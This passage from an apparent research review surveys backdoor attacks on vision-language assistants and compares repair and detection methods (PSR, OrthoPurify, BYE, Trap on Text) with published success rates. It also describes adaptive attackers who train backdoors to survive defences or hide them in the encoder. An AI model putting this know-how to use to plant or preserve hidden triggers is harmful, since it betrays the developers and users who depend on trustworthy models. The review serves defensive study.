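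Not all later attack papers test for domain shift. *CBV*, published in 2026, describes MABA as an attack that remains effective under domain shift and uses it as a baseline, but includes no experiment that trains on one collection and tests on another. Its claims of transfer are about different victim models. The *CBV* attack creates its poisoned images without access to the victim model, and it reaches an ASR of 84% to 88% on captions in four assistants.

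When the training and test images come from the same domain, MABA succeeds on 89% to 94% of triggered images in the captioning tests, about the same as *BadToken* and VL-Trojan. MABA therefore has an advantage on new image styles, but not on images that match the training data.

The same is true of kinds of trigger. *CBV* tested three in its own attack, and ASR on COCO captions was 78.40% for a patch, 74.16% for noise and 84.27% for an optimized pattern spread over the image. That range is about 10 points, compared with 98 points in the restyling experiments. A trigger's ranking on holiday photographs is little help in predicting whether it would work on medical scans.

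### A new domain and later training together

A company that adapts a downloaded assistant to its own images changes both the model and the domain. None of the assistant experiments above fine-tuned a backdoored model on a new domain and then tested the trigger there. Liang and colleagues tested their models straight after implanting the backdoor. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned on the test collection before the attack, so their results can't show whether such training would remove a backdoor. Zhou and colleagues come closer with their INFUSE attack, which had an ASR of 79.8% on a real robot after clean fine-tuning, but they attacked a vision-language-action model rather than an assistant.

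Multiplying retention by ASR-G can give a badly wrong estimate of the combined effect, and the toy model from earlier shows why. As before, an ordinary image gives the attacker's answer a score of −4 and the trigger adds 8. Suppose the trigger adds only 5 on images from a new domain, and fine-tuning lowers the ordinary score to −6 in both domains.

| | Original domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
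| Before fine-tuning | −4 + 8 = 4, or 98% | −4 + 5 = 1, or 73% |
| After fine-tuning | −6 + 8 = 2, or 88% | −6 + 5 = −1, or 27% |

Measured separately, neither change looks serious. Retention in the original domain is 90%, and ASR-G before fine-tuning is 0.74. Multiplying them predicts

$$98\% \times 0.90 \times 0.74 \approx 65\%$$

but the toy model gives 27%. An ASR near 100% hides how much room the backdoor has to weaken before it starts to fail. Each change uses up part of that room, and the backdoor fails only when both have happened.

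The estimate could also be wrong in the other direction if the trigger overrides the ordinary score instead of adding to it, because the backdoor might then survive fine-tuning equally well in both domains. If competition explains the patch's failure, fine-tuning on clean X-rays should weaken a trigger on X-rays in particular, because it strengthens the link between their ordinary content and the correct answers.

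Researchers could measure this on one assistant with two of the triggers that Liang and colleagues used, the overlay and the patch. Both start near 100% ASR, but restyling the training images affected them very differently. Researchers would implant each trigger using ordinary photographs, then measure ASR and false activation on photographs and X-rays, before and after clean fine-tuning on X-rays. They would also fine-tune a second copy of each model on the same number of clean photographs, to show how much of any change came from the new domain and how much from additional training of any kind.

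## Repair aimed at the backdoor compared with ordinary fine-tuning

A third view is that ordinary fine-tuning is unsuitable for removing backdoors because it was not designed to remove hidden behaviour. On this view, removal would need a method that finds and undoes the traces a backdoor leaves in a model's weights.

*Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a repair method aimed at the backdoor, called Perturb-Select-Restore (PSR). PSR repairs the projector using a small set of clean examples and a copy of the projector from before the suspect fine-tuning. It needs no triggered images.

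### How Perturb-Select-Restore works

The method builds on a difference between clean and backdoored projectors. Liu and colleagues took one clean LLaVA-1.5 projector and three backdoored ones, and scaled every weight slightly up or down, choosing the changes that most harmed the model's answers about clean images. As they allowed larger changes, the loss rose more in all three backdoored projectors than in the clean one.

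PSR uses this fragility to find suspicious output channels. Each layer of the projector produces a list of numbers, and a channel is one position in that list, computed from one row of weights and one bias. For channel $i$ with normal output $u_i$, PSR temporarily uses

$$\tilde{u}_i = u_i\,\theta_i\,(1+\delta_i)$$

where $\delta_i$ is a disturbance of at most 1.6% in either direction and $\theta_i$ is a score between 0 and 1, starting at 1. The repair has three steps:

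1. **Perturb.** With the model's weights frozen, PSR chooses the disturbances $\delta$ that most increase the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on clean examples.
2. **Select.** It then adjusts the scores to reduce $\mathcal{L}(\theta,\delta) + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}(\theta,0) + 0.006\sum_i\theta_i$. The last term pushes every score down, and the clean loss holds up the scores of channels that the model needs. Channels through which a disturbance does more harm tend to end up with lower scores. After 1,000 rounds of perturbing and adjusting, PSR selects the lowest-scoring 30% of channels in each layer.
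3. **Restore.** It replaces the weights and biases of those channels with their pretrained values and leaves the rest alone.

In LLaVA-1.5, whose projector ends in 4,096 channels, this restores 1,229 channels in the last layer.

### Results on the same backdoored models

Liu and colleagues tested PSR on LLaVA-1.5 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, with six attacks on each of two tasks. Every attack made the model say "you have been hacked lol". The table gives averages over the six attacks, calculated from the published results. Clean performance means the CIDEr score for captions and accuracy for questions.

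| Model and task | ASR before | After clean fine-tuning | After restoring random channels | After PSR | Clean performance before → after PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, captions | 96.1% | 48.9% | 12.9% | 0.8% | 121.8 → 121.5 |
| Qwen3-VL, captions | 94.5% | 48.1% | 41.0% | 0.5% | 126.6 → 125.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, questions | 98.6% | 56.2% | 12.0% | 0.4% | 68.8% → 66.6% |
| Qwen3-VL, questions | 93.6% | 77.4% | 8.0% | 0.2% | 75.1% → 75.5% |

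After PSR, ASR was never above 1.7%. Clean fine-tuning, which trained only the projector for two passes, usually either removed a backdoor or barely weakened it. ASR stayed above 91% for all three patch attacks on both models and both tasks. For the three attacks that alter the whole image (an overlay, a warp and a hidden signal), ASR fell below 4% in nine of twelve cases. In one of those nine, Qwen3-VL's accuracy on ordinary questions also fell, from 80.4% to 0.2%.

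Clean performance after PSR was good except in one case. The VLOOD attack had already reduced LLaVA's question-answering accuracy to 41.6%, and PSR reduced it further, to 26.6%.

Restoring the same number of channels as PSR, but choosing them at random, removed most of the backdoor in LLaVA (see the random-channels column). For the plain patch on captions, it did slightly better than PSR (0.66% ASR against 0.84%). Much of the repair therefore comes from undoing part of the attacker's training, regardless of which part. Using PSR's scores to choose the channels makes the most difference for Qwen3-VL captions, where random restoration left an average ASR of 41%.

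Restoring every channel removes the backdoor completely, but it also removes everything useful that the projector learned. Qwen3-VL's CIDEr score was 68.8 with all channels restored, compared with 123 to 126 when PSR restored 30% of them.

### A second repair and a conflicting baseline

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, use the pretrained weights differently. Their method, OrthoPurify, subtracts the pretrained weights from the suspect ones to get the total update $\Delta W$, then finds the ten directions in which each weight matrix changed most. For comparison, it fine-tunes the pretrained model for eight steps on 64 clean examples and finds the main directions of that update too. Directions more than 50° away from anything in the clean update are treated as the backdoor's. With those directions as the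 columns of $D$, the repaired weights are

$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{suspect}} - \Delta W\,D\,D^{\top}$$

The attack success rate (ASR) fell to 0% for the same six named attacks on the same two models and tasks. The choice of directions clearly mattered here, because removing three random directions from the ten left an average ASR of 70.7% for the patch on LLaVA captions, with wide variation between draws.

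Both papers conclude that clean fine-tuning is unreliable, but they disagree about when it fails. These are their results for LLaVA-1.5 captions.

| Attack | Liu and colleagues: ASR before → after clean fine-tuning | Yang and colleagues: ASR before → after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNet) | 99.4% → 99.4% | 99.4% → 98.4% |
| Overlay (Blended) | 95.4% → 0.0% | 97.9% → 93.2% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 92.4% → 0.0% | 98.6% → 96.3% |
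| VLOOD | 98.7% → 98.7% | 81.6% → 28.3% |

The attacks have the same names but differ in some details. In VLOOD, for example, Liu and colleagues replaced the whole answer with the attacker's phrase, while Yang and colleagues inserted the phrase into a normal answer. The fine-tuning may also have differed. Yang and colleagues used 1,000 clean examples at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$, but Liu and colleagues give neither figure.

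The patch result is the most convincing because both papers report it, though they share two authors and so aren't fully independent. In Yang and colleagues' run, clean training did change the patched model, raising its CIDEr score from 121 to 135, but ASR fell by only one point.

People who design repairs also have the opposite incentive to people who design attacks, since a weak fine-tuning baseline makes a repair look better. Neither paper reports clean fine-tuning at a range of learning rates, so the averages above don't show how well a carefully tuned run could do.

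### What the repairs assume

PSR relies on the pretrained projector being trustworthy. That is reasonable if a company pays a contractor to adapt a well-known public model and suspects the contractor. If the public model itself contains the backdoor, PSR would restore the backdoored values, and OrthoPurify would not check them because it covers only later changes.

Discarding the suspect model and repeating the fine-tuning is simpler for a developer who has a trustworthy pretrained model. Repair is useful mainly to someone who lacks the data to do that. Neither paper compares its repair with a full fine-tuning of the trustworthy model on the few clean examples available.

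PSR also assumes that the backdoor can be disabled in the projector. Liu and colleagues trained every backdoor there, with the encoder and backbone frozen, and acknowledge that they haven't tested backdoors in other parts of the model. If an attacker changed only the encoder, the suspect projector would be identical to the pretrained one and restoring it would do nothing. Such an attack is realistic, since *BackdoorVLM* implanted jailbreaks by training either the encoder or the backbone alone.

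Yang and colleagues justify the focus on the projector by noting that anyone can detect changes to an encoder or backbone by comparing it with its published version. That works only if the fine-tuning was supposed to leave those parts unchanged.

OrthoPurify also reduced ASR to 0% for two backdoors trained into all 7 billion parameters of LLaVA. For BadVision, which attacks only the vision encoder, ASR fell from 96.9% to 6.8%, compared with a false activation rate of 2.7%. Targeted repair can therefore work outside the projector, but only one encoder attack was tested, and no backdoor in the backbone alone.

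Both teams also tested attackers who know the defence. Liu and colleagues simulated all of PSR while implanting backdoors in Qwen3-VL and trained the backdoors to survive it, but ASR was at most 2.9% after the real repair. OrthoPurify did worse at its default angle threshold of 50°. When the attacker penalised changes outside the directions of clean training, ASR stayed between 91% and 96% after the repair. Lowering the threshold to 20° brought ASR to 0%, but a defender who saw only normal captions would not have known that the default had failed. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest using the lowest threshold that preserves clean performance.

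These attackers could change only the projector. One who knew about PSR could simply put the backdoor somewhere else.

### Filtering the training data

Another approach is to remove the poisoned examples so that the final model never learns from them. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, do this with a method called Believe Your Eyes (BYE). It first fine-tunes a model on the suspect data, then measures how the model spreads its attention over each training image as it begins to answer. If $a_t$ is the share of attention on image square $t$, the entropy is

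$$H = -\sum_t a_t \log a_t$$

Entropy is high when attention is spread out and low when it is concentrated on a few squares, which tends to happen when a trigger patch is present. BYE picks the layers in which the training images fall into two clear groups, discards the low-entropy group and fine-tunes again on the rest.

The researchers poisoned 10% of four datasets: science questions, diagrams, photographs with captions and satellite images. In LLaVA-1.5, filtering reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from between 83% and 100% to at most 1.4%. In InternVL2.5, another open assistant, filtering left ASR between 6.9% and 12.4%. Clean performance fell by no more than 2.1 points. Dropping a random 20% of the data left ASR above 76% in every case.

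The filter caught only 82% of the 1,000 poisoned captioned photographs for InternVL2.5, which left about 180 in the training set, and ASR was 12.4%. All the triggers were patches, which give attention a place to concentrate. An overlay covers the whole picture, so it might not produce the same signal.

Filtering training data can't help somebody who downloads a finished model. They usually don't have the data, and deleting poisoned examples wouldn't change a model already trained on them. BYE works for a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data, because the company can discard the first model and train again on the filtered data.

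In a related paper on fine-tuning services, *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* (AAAI 2026), Rong, Huang and colleagues check each input when somebody uses the model, instead of filtering the training data. Their method, Trap on Text, replaces the question with random words and queries the model again. If the answer repeats a phrase and the model stays about as confident, it flags the image as triggered. The method cut the attack success rate from over 91% to at most 0.3% on two datasets, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

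This check can protect the user of a backdoored model, but it leaves the backdoor in the weights. It suits the behaviour in the tests, where the model refuses regardless of the question. It would probably miss a backdoor that jailbreaks the model, because the answer would then depend on the harmful request and change when random words replaced it.

### What a removal claim should report

A low ASR straight after a repair isn't enough to show that the backdoor is gone. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) showed this on image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They took repaired models with very low ASR and trained them for five passes on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger. Models repaired with two of the best methods regained an average of about 82 and 85 points of ASR. Models that had never had a backdoor still had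 low ASR after the same training, so the repaired models must have kept some of the old backdoor.

A convincing claim should therefore report at least four measurements, each with false activation and clean performance beside it:

- **ASR on the known trigger**, before and after the repair. The scoring should also catch partial versions of the attacker's answer.
- **ASR on near variants**, such as the same patch moved, shrunk or faded. Min and colleagues reactivated backdoors in repaired classifiers by adding small, specially computed changes to triggered images, without touching the weights.
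- **ASR on new image domains**, again before and after the repair. A repair that relies on clean holiday photographs may stop the trigger on photographs but not on scans.
- **ASR after further training**, both on ordinary clean data, as the next developer might do, and on a few poisoned examples. The second test needs a model that never had the backdoor as a control, because enough poisoned examples will implant one in any model.

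Liu and colleagues report ASR only for the trigger used in training, and only straight after the repair. Yang and colleagues retrained repaired models on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. Models repaired by two pruning methods regained a high ASR with as few as 50 examples, while ASR rose much more slowly in models repaired with OrthoPurify. They also showed that OrthoPurify works when the defender's clean data come from a different collection, but they didn't test the trigger itself on a new domain.

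All these measurements require a known trigger, so someone who has downloaded a suspect model can't make them. They have to judge a repair by how well it worked on backdoors of the same kind that researchers planted in the same part of a model.
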